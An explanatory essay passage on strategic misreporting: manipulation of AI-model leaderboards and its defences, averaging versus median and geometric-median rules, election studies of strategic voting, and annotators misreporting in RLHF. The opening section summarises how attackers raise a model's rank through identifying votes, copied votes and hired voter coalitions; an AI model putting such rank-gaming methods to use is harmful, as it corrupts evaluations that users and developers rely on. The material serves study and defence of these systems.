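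Another defence is to reject or discount prompts that someone has used before, so the attacker must train the software again for each new one. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.20 per prompt, or about $450,000 for 206,000 pairs. This defence is much weaker against developers promoting their own models, since they may be able to recognise their models' answers without the software, for instance by a hidden watermark.

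Looking for suspicious voting patterns works less well. Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that kept giving the same answer removed 80 per cent of the gain from the simplest attack. A statistical test caught some other attackers, but it caught only 20 per cent of those who cast about a fifth of their votes normally, and these attackers lost less than 15 per cent of their gain in rank.

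Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradict the existing scores. In the strictest version, they dropped any vote against a model that the scores gave more than a 70 per cent chance of winning. The attacker still gained six or seven places. The filter also discards every honest vote for a clear underdog, which would make it harder for an underrated new model to rise.

Some ways of influencing the ranking involve no dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised models by up to 15 places by adding copies of real votes on prompts in a language the target model handled well. Adding copies of a rival that the target usually beats also raised it by up to 15 places, and combining the two methods raised it by up to 45. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from copied rivals to eight places but slightly increased the average gain. Fleisig and colleagues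 suggest countering skewed prompts by grouping similar ones and giving each group equal weight.

Huang and colleagues concede that no defence is likely to stop an attacker who can afford to hire many people to vote. Identity checks would not exclude these voters, because they would be a coalition of real people with one genuine account each, rather than one person using false names.

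## What happens when raters give scores instead of choosing?

Raters often give numbers instead of choosing among alternatives. Suppose a platform asks its users how strict its content filter should be, from 0 for no filtering to 1 for the strictest setting, and adopts the average answer. Every answer then affects the result, so a rater no longer needs a near tie to make a difference. But in a group of n raters, changing one answer from 0 to 1 moves the average by only 1/n.

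### One rater's influence on an average

A rater's *target* is the result they would like best. A rater with a target of 0.5 who expects an average of about 0.32 can report 1 instead, which raises the average of 10,000 raters' scores by 0.00005. The supporter of c in the earlier plurality example expected a gain of 0.004, which is 80 times as large, but that gain depended on the belief that the other two alternatives were exactly level. The gain from exaggerating a score is practically certain, and the rater needs to know only that the average will be below 0.5.

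In *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004) call a rule *threshold strategy-proof* if a rater in a large enough group can gain only a limited amount of utility by reporting something other than their favourite result. They assume that utilities are *Lipschitz*, which means that a change in the result changes a rater's utility by at most a constant L times the size of the change. When n raters' scores on a 0 to 1 scale are averaged, one rater can move the average by at most 1/n, and so can gain at most L/n. This limit holds whatever the other raters report, so it also covers a rater who knows all the other reports.

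Small influence thus guarantees small gains. Peters and colleagues proved the converse for anonymous rules, which are threshold strategy-proof only if each rater's influence on the result tends to zero as the group grows. They also showed that, with at least five raters, the average is the only anonymous and *unanimous* rule that achieves this standard with the smallest possible group. A rule is unanimous if, whenever all raters give the same score, the result is that score. If n raters switch from 0 to 1 one at a time, the result under a unanimous rule must also go from 0 to 1, so at least one switch must move it by 1/n or more. The average does well because no switch moves it by more than 1/n.

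### When everyone exaggerates

Suppose 60 per cent of raters have a target of 0.2 and 40 per cent have a target of 0.5. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.32. The larger group can pull it down towards its target by reporting 0, and the smaller group can pull it up by reporting 1.

| Who exaggerates | Reports of the 60% | Reports of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
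| Only the 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Only the 40% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Everyone | 0 | 1 | **0.40** |

If only one group exaggerates, it gets its target almost exactly, and the honest group ends up further from its own. If both do, the average is 0.40, and no rater can bring it closer to their target by changing their report. Raters who want 0.2 would like a lower average but are already reporting 0, and those who want 0.5 are already reporting 1.

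The number of raters does not appear in the table. With a million raters, each person who wants 0.5 raises the average by only 0.0000005, but 400,000 of them together raise it by 0.2. The others lower it by 0.12, so the average ends up 0.08 higher than it would be with honest scores. Having more raters makes each one's gain negligible but does not bring the average closer to the honest one.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, describe the equilibrium for any set of single-peaked preferences. A rater whose target is above the average reports the highest score, and a rater whose target is below it reports the lowest, unless some score in between would bring the average exactly to their target. The equilibrium average is unique and equals the median of 2n − 1 numbers: the n targets and the fractions 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n.

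In a large group there is a simpler formula. Almost everyone reports 0 or 1, so the average equals the share of raters reporting 1, who are the raters with targets above the average. If F(y) is the share of raters with targets of at most y, the equilibrium result is therefore the y that solves

y = 1 − F(y).

For example, if targets are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, then F(y) = 2y in that range and the result is 1/3, although honest scores would average 1/4.

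Raters cannot improve on this equilibrium by forming coalitions. Those who all want a higher result already give the highest possible score, and those on opposite sides of the result cannot agree on which way to move it. A rater with extra accounts could still move the result, since each account adds another extreme score.

Uncertainty about other raters doesn't restore honesty under averaging, as it can under plurality. *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) studies raters who know only the distribution of the others' targets. In a small group, a rater with a moderate target may give a moderate report for fear of overshooting. Raters exaggerate more as the group grows, because no single report can move the average far and this fear disappears. The range of targets for which a moderate report is best shrinks to nothing, and the result approaches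 the same y as before.

### How far an average can move

The difference between the equilibrium and the honest average has a limit. In a large group, a share y of raters report 1 in equilibrium, and each of them has a target of at least y. If μ is the honest average, it must be at least y × y, so y is at most √μ. The same argument from the other end of the scale gives

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ.

If the honest average is 0.5, exaggeration can move the result to anywhere between about 0.29 and 0.71, a shift of up to about 0.21. Renault and Trannoy's bounds allow a larger shift, of 0.25, when the honest average is 0.25, although they call 0.21 the largest possible. The larger shift happens if half the raters want 0.5 and half want 0, because the first half all report 1 and the result is 0.5. In relative terms, the effect is worst near the ends of the scale. If 10 per cent of raters want 0.1 and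 the rest want 0, the honest average is 0.01, but the 10 per cent all report 1 and the result is 0.10, ten times as high.

Exaggeration does no harm when the raters' preferred scores are already at the extremes. If 51 per cent want 0 and 49 per cent want 1, they report those scores and the average is 0.49, which protects a large minority.

Some countries allocate part of their tax revenue by averaging taxpayers' choices, weighted by how much tax each one pays. Spain lets taxpayers direct up to 0.5 per cent of their income tax to the Catholic Church or to non-governmental organisations. French firms can choose which colleges and training programmes receive their training tax. Renault and Trannoy note that small French firms typically support a single institution, which is what the theory predicts, but a firm that cares about only one college would do the same.

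They suggest limiting the range of permitted reports when the average is likely to be near an end of the scale. In the 60/40 example, a maximum report of 0.8 would produce an average of 0.32, the same as honest reporting, while a maximum of 0.5 would produce 0.20. To pick the right limit, a designer must already know the raters' targets. Removing the limits would be far worse, since any rater could then move the average anywhere by reporting a large enough number.

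### Why the median is strategy-proof

Using the median of the reported scores as the result removes the motive to exaggerate, provided that raters' preferences are *single-peaked*. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, define this for results on a line to mean that each rater has one favourite result and, of two results on the same side of it, always prefers the nearer. A rater may still dislike a result that is 0.1 too high more or less than one that is 0.1 too low.

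In the 60/40 example, the median is 0.20. A rater who wants 0.5 cannot raise the median by reporting 1 instead, because their report was already above it. They could move the median only by reporting a score below 0.20, which could only push it further from their target. Even if all the raters who want 0.5 coordinated, they could not raise the median, because they are only 40 per cent of the group.

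With an even number of raters, the tie-breaking method matters. Suppose two raters have targets of 0.4 and 0.8, and the rule takes the midpoint of the two middle reports, 0.6. The rater who wants 0.4 can get it by reporting 0. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports avoids this problem.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), the economist Hervé Moulin studied which other rules work, among those that use only the raters' favourites. If such a rule is strategy-proof, anonymous and Pareto efficient, it takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers, called *phantom voters*. Putting half of the phantoms at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. Putting all of them at 0 gives the lowest report.

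Spacing the phantoms evenly at 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n gives the formula that Renault and Trannoy found for the equilibrium of averaging. A designer can therefore get the same result, 0.40 in the example, without anyone having to exaggerate. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes this *uniform phantom* rule as an approximation to the average. The rule has the same worst-case error as the averaging equilibrium, about 0.25 in a large group.

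Jennings and colleagues show that the uniform phantom rule is the only strategy-proof rule that is *proportional*, meaning that if every rater wants either 0 or 1, the result equals the share who want 1. They also show that when all targets are equally likely and the designer uses a loss measure that weighs large gaps more heavily, this rule has the highest expected welfare of any strategy-proof rule, which makes it the best choice on these terms for a designer who wants a result close to the honest average.

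### What the median ignores

The ordinary median does not depend on how far the other raters' scores are from it. If the 40 per cent in the example wanted 1 instead of 0.5, the average of the honest scores would rise from 0.32 to 0.52, while the median would stay at 0.20. The median can also jump when a few people change their minds. If 51 per cent want 0 and 49 per cent want 1, the median is 0. If two per cent of the group then move from 0 to 1, it becomes 1.

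A single rater's influence on the median therefore need not vanish as the group grows. If half of the other raters report 0 and half report 1, the last rater can put the median anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the group is. This does not contradict the theorem of Peters and colleagues. The median is anonymous and leaves raters with single-peaked preferences nothing to gain by misreporting, but the theorem also covers raters whose preferences have more than one peak.

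Suppose a rater would like no filter at all but prefers a strict filter at 0.9 to a partial one at 0.4, which they think would have the faults of both extremes. If half of the other raters report 0.4 and half report 1, the median is 0.4 when this rater honestly reports 0, and 0.9 when they report 0.9. The gain from misreporting does not shrink as the group grows. If the scores were averaged instead, the same rater could gain only a tiny amount in a large group. The median is therefore safer when preferences have a single peak, but the average limits each rater's gain whatever shape the preferences have.

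### Scores on several dimensions

Raters may have to score several things at once, such as how strictly the platform should filter violence, nudity and insults. Each report is then a point in d dimensions, with one coordinate per topic. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each coordinate separately.

This rule is strategy-proof if raters want to minimise the straight-line distance between the result and their target. The square of this distance is the sum of the squared gaps in each coordinate. A misreport can only widen the gap in a coordinate or leave it unchanged, so it cannot reduce the total. The argument also works if some coordinates matter more to the rater than others.

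Strategy-proofness fails if the result a rater wants in one coordinate depends on the result in another. For instance, a rater may care mainly about the total amount of filtering. If the median for violence is stricter than they would like, they may want the nudity filter to be more lenient than their original target, and they can gain by reporting a lower number for it.

Few strategy-proof rules are available when raters care about straight-line distance. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026, preprint) considers anonymous and unanimous rules under two further conditions. If all reports shift by the same amount, the result must shift by that amount too, and no single rater can move the result arbitrarily far. Any strategy-proof rule that meets these conditions picks a fixed rank, such as the median or the third-lowest report, along each of a fixed set of perpendicular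 axes. Kim and Roush proved a similar result for two dimensions in 1984.

Jia also compares rules by the total distance between the result and the raters' targets. Among anonymous strategy-proof rules for at least three raters, the coordinate-wise median has the best worst-case ratio of this total to the smallest possible total. The ratio is never more than about 1.55, in any number of dimensions. Treating raters unequally can do better in a small group. With four raters in three or more dimensions, counting one rater's report twice guarantees a ratio of at most about 1.41, while the coordinate-wise median cannot guarantee less than 1.49. This advantage disappears as the number of raters grows.

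### When the scores must add up

The coordinate-wise median can produce a result that no rater would accept. Suppose three raters are dividing a budget among three projects, and each wants to give everything to a different one. Their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each project gets one report of 1 and two of 0, so each median is 0 and the rule spends nothing.

The same example shows that coalitions can manipulate the rule. If all three raters instead report an equal split, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that becomes the result. Each rater is then about 0.82 from their target instead of 1, so all three gain.

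*Moving-phantom* rules keep the total fixed. They add phantom voters to the reports for each project and raise the phantoms gradually from 0 until the medians add up to 1. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes several such rules. In one, Independent Markets, the phantoms for three raters are at t, 2t/3, t/3 and 0, where t rises from 0 to 1. In the example, the reports for each project are 1, 0 and 0, so the median of all seven numbers is t/3. The three medians add up to 1 when t reaches 1, and each project gets a third of the budget.

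All moving-phantom rules are strategy-proof if raters measure their loss by adding up the gaps between the result and their proposal on each project. Small changes to these rules can make them lose this property. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) describes Independent Markets, one of these rules, as a separate market for each project, with every rater having money to spend in each. If raters instead divide a single sum among all the markets, they can gain by misreporting when there are three or more projects.

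These rules can also produce less total utility than is possible. Cembrano and colleagues measure a rater's utility by how much of the budget goes where the rater wanted it. They require that when each rater wants to fund only one project, each project's share of the budget equals its share of supporters. Under any rule that meets this requirement, the maximum possible total utility can be (√q + 1)/2 times what the rule achieves, where q is the number of projects. With nine projects, that is twice as much. They construct a strategy-proof rule that never does worse than this.

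### The geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the reports. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. In the budget example it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because it always lies within the region spanned by the reports. Engineers often use it to combine data from many users when some may be malicious, since no minority can move it arbitrarily far.

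The geometric median is the point where the pulls would balance if every rater pulled the result towards their report with the same strength. Moving a report further away in the same direction has no effect, so a rater can manipulate the result only by changing the direction of their pull.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which changing direction helps. One of three raters reports a point so far to the right that their pull is always to the right. Three equal pulls balance only if they are 120 degrees apart, so the result must lie on a fixed line through the second rater's report. The third rater can slide the result along this line by moving their report. If they report honestly, the line from the result to their target meets the fixed line at 60 degrees. Sliding the result until the angle is 90 degrees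 brings it about 13 per cent closer to their target.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the gain from misreporting by dividing the result's distance from the rater's target under an honest report by its distance under the best misreport. A rule is *α-strategyproof* if this ratio is at most 1 + α at every profile, so a rule with α = 0 is strategy-proof. In the three-rater example, the ratio is about 1.15. They prove that no value of α works for the geometric median, because other profiles make the ratio arbitrarily large.

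### How much one rater can gain in a large group

Large groups come closer to strategy-proofness if the other raters' reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution. To find the limit on what a rater can gain by misreporting, El-Mhamdi and colleagues begin with the set of results that one rater can reach. The other raters' reports resist any movement of the result away from their own geometric median, and the resistance may be stronger in some directions than in others. The *Hessian* H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance to the reports, describes this resistance. H has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the resistance along each one is its eigenvalue λ.

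Moving the result by a small distance x in one of these directions takes a force of about nλx. A single rater pulls with a force of 1, so they can move the result by about 1/(nλ) in that direction. The results that the rater can reach form an ellipsoid that is longest in the direction where λ is smallest.

If the rater's target is inside the ellipsoid, an honest report moves the result to the target. If the target is outside, an honest report moves the result to the surface, but usually not to the point nearest the target. If u is the direction from the honest result to the target, the surface's outward normal at the honest result points along Hu. When u and Hu point the same way, the honest result is already the nearest point. The larger the angle between them, the more the rater may gain by reporting a different target.

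The bound uses the largest such angle:

SKEW(H) = max over u of 1/cos(angle between u and Hu) − 1.

As the number of raters grows, the probability that anyone can gain by a factor of more than 1 + SKEW(H) plus any small allowance tends to zero. The bound on the gain ratio does not itself tend to zero.

If Λ is the largest eigenvalue of H divided by the smallest, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that

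SKEW(H) ≥ (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1,

with equality in two dimensions. Equality in fact holds in any number of dimensions. Every eigenvalue λ lies between the smallest, a, and the largest, b, so (λ − a)(b − λ) ≥ 0, which rearranges to λ² + ab ≤ (a + b)λ. Adding this up over the eigenvectors for a direction u of length 1 gives |Hu|² + ab ≤ (a + b)(u · Hu). The left side is at least 2√(ab)|Hu|, so |Hu|/(u · Hu), which is 1/cos of the angle, is at most (a + b)/(2√(ab)). This is the formula above with Λ = b/a.

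| Eigenvalue ratio Λ | SKEW(H) | Closest a misreport can bring the result, as a share of the honest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 25 | 1.60 | 38% |
| 100 | 4.05 | 20% |

The theorem requires at least five dimensions. The average distance has a sharp corner at every report, and the proof works only if there are no corners near the result. In five or more dimensions, random reports are sparse enough to make this very likely. The theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of raters.

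The large ratios in the table apply only to raters whose targets are almost exactly at the result. If the eigenvalues are around 1 and there are 10,000 raters, one rater can move the result by about 0.0001. A change of this size can greatly reduce a distance of 0.0001 but barely changes a distance of 0.5. In absolute terms, each rater's possible gain shrinks like 1/n, as it does under an average.

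El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the effect of unequal resistance in a simulation. They drew 500,000 reports from a two-dimensional normal distribution with variance c in one direction and 1/c in the other. They then added 5,000 strategic raters, with about 1 per cent of the voting power, who shared a target and a misreport. As c increased, the distribution became more stretched and the possible gain rose. The theorem does not cover this simulation, which has only two dimensions. The 5,000 raters also acted as a coalition, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues chose their target for being easy to exploit, so the gains do not represent those of a typical rater.

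### Why polarised dimensions make it worse

Resistance is unequal when the reports vary much more in one direction than in others. A rater resists a small movement of the result only if it changes the direction of that rater's pull. Sideways movement does this, but movement directly towards or away from the rater's report does not. If most reports are spread out along one line, for instance from lenient to strict, most raters resist movement away from the line but not along it, so the result moves easily along that line and hardly at all in other directions.

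A strategic rater therefore does best to aim more along the polarised dimension than their true target would suggest, because the same pull moves the result further there. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle: if many raters do this, their reports become even more concentrated along the polarised line, which strengthens the motive to do it again. Raters might end up ignoring every other dimension. This is an inference from their proof, not a theorem, but it exposes a weakness in the bound, because H depends on the distribution of *reports*, which may already be more polarised than the raters' real targets.

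The problem grows if the polarised dimension is also the one raters care about most. Suppose there are two dimensions, the first is polarised, and resistance is nine times as strong in the second. The bound on α is 0.67 for a rater who cares equally about both dimensions, and 3.56 for one who counts gaps in the polarised dimension three times as heavily as gaps in the other. It is zero for a rater who counts gaps in the polarised dimension a third as heavily, because this rater's priorities match the resistance.

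The *skewed geometric median* is meant to correct this by giving each rater less power over the polarised dimension and more over the others. It stretches or shrinks the space, finds the geometric median there and converts the result back to the original scale.

Suppose, as an idealised case, that all reports lie on two perpendicular lines through the result, and that resistance along the polarised line is a quarter of the resistance across it. Stretching the polarised line by a factor of about 1.59 makes the two resistances equal. One rater can then move the result only 63 per cent as far along the polarised line as before, but 59 per cent further across it. For raters who care equally about both dimensions, the bound falls from 0.25 to zero.

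The right correction is much harder to find for realistic distributions, because rescaling the space moves the geometric median and changes the resistance around it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable rescaling always exists and how to compute it. The right correction also depends on how much raters care about each dimension. If a matrix S gives a rater's weights, the bound vanishes when the resistance after rescaling is proportional to S². They state this condition in their theorem with the square root of S, but their formula and example both require the square. Raters with different priorities need different corrections, so no single rescaling can make honesty optimal for all of them.

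## Do people in large groups misreport in practice?

Elections are a good place to study misreporting in large groups because tens of thousands of people vote in each district, and many of them know from the polls which candidates have a chance. A ballot doesn't show whether a voter reported their true preference, so researchers need other evidence of voters' preferences to count misreports. Researchers differ in where they get that evidence and in which voters they count.

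### Who would gain, and who does it

Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, studied 24,923 survey respondents from the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. They treated respondents' ratings of the parties, from 0 to 10, as utilities. They estimated the chance that any two parties would tie for first place in a constituency from a spread of possible results centred on the real one. For example, a party with an expected 30 per cent of the vote had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. They then calculated whether each voter would do better, on average, by voting for a party other than their favourite.

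Whether a voter gains by misreporting depends on how they feel about the other candidates as well as on whether their favourite is losing. In the Colne Valley constituency in 2010, the Conservatives won and Labour finished third, just behind the Liberal Democrats. A Labour supporter who liked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as Labour would have gained by voting for them, but one who disliked them almost as much as the Conservatives would have done better to stay with Labour.

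About a third of the sample, 8,066 voters, would have gained by misreporting. Of these, 38.7 per cent cast the insincere vote that served them best, and the share rose to about half among those with the most to gain. Among voters with nothing to gain, only 3.5 per cent cast such a vote.

Even the largest gain was only about 0.0008 points on the 0 to 10 scale, or 80 cents for a voter to whom the full ten points are worth $10,000. People may misreport for so little because "don't waste your vote" is an easy rule to follow. Eggers and Vivyan ask only whether people's votes serve their interests, and do not claim that voters calculate anything. A voter who copies a well-informed friend therefore counts as strategic too.

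Six in ten of the voters who would have gained by voting for someone other than their favourite did not cast the vote that served them best. Eggers and Vivyan suggest that these voters may value supporting their favourite, think that its vote share will influence later policy or elections, or misjudge the race. Older voters responded more to the incentive to vote strategically than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones, while education made little difference. Older and richer people are also more likely to vote, so strategic voting adds somewhat to an advantage they already have.

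### Deserting a candidate who cannot win

German voters cast two votes at the same time, which lets researchers compare how the same people vote under two rules. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines its share of seats in parliament. The candidate vote elects a local representative by plurality. A supporter of a small party usually has good reason to cast the list vote honestly but to give the candidate vote to another party's candidate, because their own party's local candidate has little chance of winning.

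Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, compared list votes with candidate votes across precincts, the smallest areas that report results, in the 2005 and 2009 elections. Suppose a party's list vote is 10 points higher in one precinct than in another in the same district. If all its supporters vote sincerely, its candidate's vote should also be about 10 points higher. If they all desert a candidate who has no chance, it should be no higher. The rise in the candidate's vote for each extra point of list vote therefore gives the share of supporters who stay loyal. Spenkuch estimated that about 35 per cent of voters abandon their favourite candidate when that candidate cannot win.

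This method assumes that the list vote shows which party the voter prefers, but supporters of parties likely to miss the 5 per cent threshold for seats may misreport on that vote too. A candidate may also be less popular than their party for personal reasons, but Spenkuch compared precincts that voted on the *same* candidate, which removes most of this problem. Desertion was more common where voters had an acceptable alternative, such as the candidate of a likely coalition partner, and in elections that people regarded as critical, which also suggests that voters were acting strategically. Spenkuch calculated that about one district in ten would have had a different winner if everyone had voted sincerely, though many of these changes would have cancelled out in the national seat totals.

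In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimate that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of voters in Japan misreport by voting for someone other than their favourite. They estimate that 63.4 to 84.9 per cent are strategic, meaning that they consider only the cases in which their vote would matter. Far fewer misreport because a strategic voter still votes honestly when their favourite is one of the two leading candidates.

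The method relies on differences between places. Kawai and Watanabe (2010) explain it in detail in the working-paper version of *Inferring Strategic Voting*. They used results from 175 districts in the 2005 election, broken down by municipality. For example, two liberal municipalities might have similar populations, but one is in a liberal district and the other is in a conservative district where the liberal candidate has no chance. If everyone votes sincerely, the two should vote alike. If the one in the conservative district votes more for the centrist candidate, strategic voting can explain the difference. This assumes that age, income, education and the candidates' characteristics predict preferences well enough, and that all voters in a district have the same beliefs about which candidates could tie. The estimates are ranges because many beliefs fit the same results.

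The table shows that much of the disagreement between countries comes from counting different groups.

| Country | Voters counted | Share who misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Those who would gain by it | 38.7% |
| Britain | Those who would not gain | 3.5% |
| Britain | Everyone in the sample | 14.9% |
| Germany | Those whose favourite candidate cannot win | about 35% |
| Japan | All voters | 1.4–4.2% |

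The Japanese study's abstract describes its last figure as a share of strategic voters, and the working paper's abstract uses the same wording. But the working paper's text makes clear that the figure is a share of all voters, so the table presents it that way.

The German and Japanese results are more similar than they look. In the Japanese districts with three candidates, the third received about 8 per cent of the vote on average. If 35 per cent of that candidate's supporters had voted for someone else, the candidate's true support would have been nearly 13 per cent, and about 4.5 per cent of all voters would have misreported, which is just above the top of the Japanese range. Few Japanese voters misreported, probably because few had a favourite with no real chance of winning.

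Even a small share of misreports can change how many seats a party wins. The working paper, which put misreports at 2.4 to 5.5 per cent of all votes, estimated that sincere voting would have given one party 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats and another party 20 to 45 fewer.

### Insincere votes with other causes

Researchers can easily overcount strategic votes by treating every insincere vote as strategic. Meffert et al. (2011) found that factors other than strategy explain most insincere votes and called this common practice misleading. Blais and Gschwend (2010) excluded desertions explained by the most important non-strategic reason for leaving a party and assumed that the rest were mostly strategic, so desertions for any reason they had not thought of would count as strategic. According to Spenkuch, earlier work showed that estimates can also differ by a factor of seven depending on survey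 design.

The British study avoids part of this problem by comparing voters who would gain from misreporting with voters who would not. Protest votes and mistakes can occur in both groups, so they cannot easily explain why the first group misreports eleven times as often as the second. They may explain the 586 voters who cast an insincere vote when an honest one would have served them better, although some of these voters may have given ratings that did not match their real preferences.

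Small laboratory elections allow tighter control because the experimenter can set what each result is worth to each participant. In experiments by Forsythe, Myerson and others, summarised by Kawai and Watanabe, participants voted strategically in three-candidate plurality contests, and did so more when they had seen polls or shared a history of earlier votes. These groups were far too small to show how people vote when their chance of changing the result is one in thousands.

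The Japanese study and Spenkuch's 2013 paper both divide people into honest and strategic types, which may also be a mistake. In *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, Spenkuch (2018) ran further tests on German data and concluded that voters do not fall neatly into these groups. Neither the theory that voters think only about pivotal cases nor the theory that they vote to express support fitted the main features of the data. A share of 35 per cent may therefore mean that many people sometimes misreport, rather than that a fixed third of the population always would.

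### Would another voting rule remove the temptation?

Supporters of instant-runoff voting argue that it lets people vote honestly, because a vote for a hopeless candidate passes to the voter's next choice. Eggers and Nowacki tested this in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, using preferences from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 voters. They calculated how much each voter would gain by misreporting under each rule, given uncertainty about the result and different amounts of strategic voting by others. They did not measure how many people misreport.

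If voters have fairly precise beliefs and few others vote strategically, the average gain from strategic voting is about five times as large under plurality as under instant runoff. The gap widens when voters are less certain and strategic voting is more common. But when beliefs are precise and everyone else votes honestly, on average more voters would gain by misreporting under instant runoff than under plurality, though each would gain less. Instant runoff is therefore the better choice for reducing the size of the incentive to misreport, but it may not reduce the number of voters who have one.

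A later letter, *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting election*, uses simulations to argue that a voter has a similar chance of casting a decisive vote under both rules, and so may have similar strategic opportunities. This doesn't refute the first result. A decisive vote gives a voter a reason to misreport only if the honest ballot would produce the worse result, and under instant runoff an honest ballot often already helps the voter's second choice.

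### When raters can see the average

Many websites show the average rating before a visitor adds their own, so raters know which way to exaggerate. If 99 people have given a product an average of 3 stars, a rater who thinks it deserves 4 can raise the average to 3.02 by giving it 5, rather than to 3.01 by giving it 4.

Germany's 2005 election offers a rough parallel. A candidate died shortly before the vote, so one district had to vote later than the rest. Spenkuch's *Please don't vote for me* describes how voters there knew the results everywhere else and knew that a party could gain seats by receiving *fewer* votes, because of a flaw in the system. He estimated that at least 9 per cent of voters behaved strategically. People can evidently act on a running total, even when that means withholding votes from a party they support. But these voters had a much stronger reason to do so than raters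 have, because a seat in parliament was at stake rather than one hundredth of a star.

A run of extreme late ratings may be honest rather than exaggerated, because people who strongly disagree with the average may be more likely to leave a rating. Hiding the average from some visitors would not fully settle whether raters exaggerate, since seeing it might change what a person thinks of the product. A better test would show everyone the average and tell a random half that their rating will not count towards it. If the other half gave ratings further from the average, both above and below it, exaggeration would be the most likely explanation.

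### What do raters of AI outputs have at stake?

Voters care who wins and usually know who is in contention. A person comparing two answers from a language model may neither care about the outcome nor know which outcomes are in contention. Raters also differ greatly in how much they have at stake.

Paid annotators work under instructions, and developers can check their answers. Annotators whose answers often differ from what the developer expects may lose the job, so misreporting strategically means risking wages to influence a model they may never use. The checks also give annotators a reason to guess the expected answer. This can hide what they really think, but they do it to keep the job, not to change the model, so it isn't a misreport in the sense used here.

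Ordinary users face no such checks. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive or obligation to judge carefully. The platform cannot insert test questions with known answers, because the users choose the questions. Users who have already read both answers gain little from choosing between them, so they seem more likely to answer carelessly than to misreport strategically.

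Volunteers with a cause are much more like voters. They may join because they want a model to treat a political or religious subject differently, they lose no pay by misreporting, and they may have an organiser who tells them which answers to favour. If they care about everyone who will use the model, the stake may also seem large to them. The election studies are therefore a better guide to such volunteers than to paid staff. But neither those studies nor the annotation papers discussed in this section measure strategic misreporting by AI raters in the field, so the comparison between paid staff, users and volunteers is based on their incentives rather than on observed rates.

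### When is a misreport a broken instruction?

Whether a rater does anything wrong by misreporting depends on what the developer asked for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- *Extension*: annotators judge new cases as the system's designers would.
- *Evidence*: annotators supply information, either about facts or about what a community thinks.
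- *Authority*: annotators help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of a wider population.

Suppose an annotator thinks a model is too cautious. They see a guarded answer and a reckless one. They prefer the guarded one but mark the reckless one as better, hoping to move the finished model towards something in between.

If the annotator's role is extension, meaning that they should judge as the designers would, then misreporting breaks an instruction. So does honestly reporting a preference that the annotator knows the designers do not share, because the designers did not ask for the annotator's own view. Coyne notes that designers in this case have no reason to keep a judgment they think is wrong.

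An annotator who misreports when their role is to provide evidence has given false evidence, unlike one who honestly holds an unusual view. An unusual answer may be a mistake if the question is whether a statement is true. But a developer who wants to know what the community thinks needs to include unusual views, because removing them would bias the result.

If the raters' role is to exercise authority, the same report looks more like tactical voting in a parliament. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature". A legislator who votes for a second choice to stop a worse option uses their vote without breaking an instruction. Other members may still object, and the group may agree on a rule against it, but the objection would be about fair political conduct.

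Coyne holds that annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and, probably, only if the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Volunteers who select themselves because they support a cause do not meet the first condition, so on Coyne's account they have no claim to decide for everyone else, even if they see their misreports as political acts.

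Raters can infer which role they have from the wording of a question. Coyne gives "Which best fits company policy?" as an example that suggests extension, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" as one that suggests authority. Raters can tell from the second question that their answer may change the system, which gives them a reason to think about how to change it. Developers could avoid that question if they want sincere judgments of individual answers, but if they want raters to exercise authority, they can hardly hide the effect those raters will have.

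### Strategic, careless or sincere?

A developer who sees an unexpected answer usually cannot tell why the rater gave it. In Cai and Li's model, a user compares answers from two language models, A and B. If a fully attentive user would prefer A with probability μ, and η is the user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then the user picks A with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Cai and Li give an example of two different users who produce the same data. One is fully attentive (η = 1) and prefers A 60 per cent of the time (μ = 0.6). The other is mostly careless (η = 0.2) but would always prefer A if they paid attention (μ = 1). Both pick A 60 per cent of the time.

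Suppose a third person answers strategically. They prefer each model's answers half the time but want to promote A, so they name A in one in five of the cases where they prefer B. They also pick A 60 per cent of the time. More data from these three people would make the estimate of 60 per cent more precise but wouldn't show which of them was honest.

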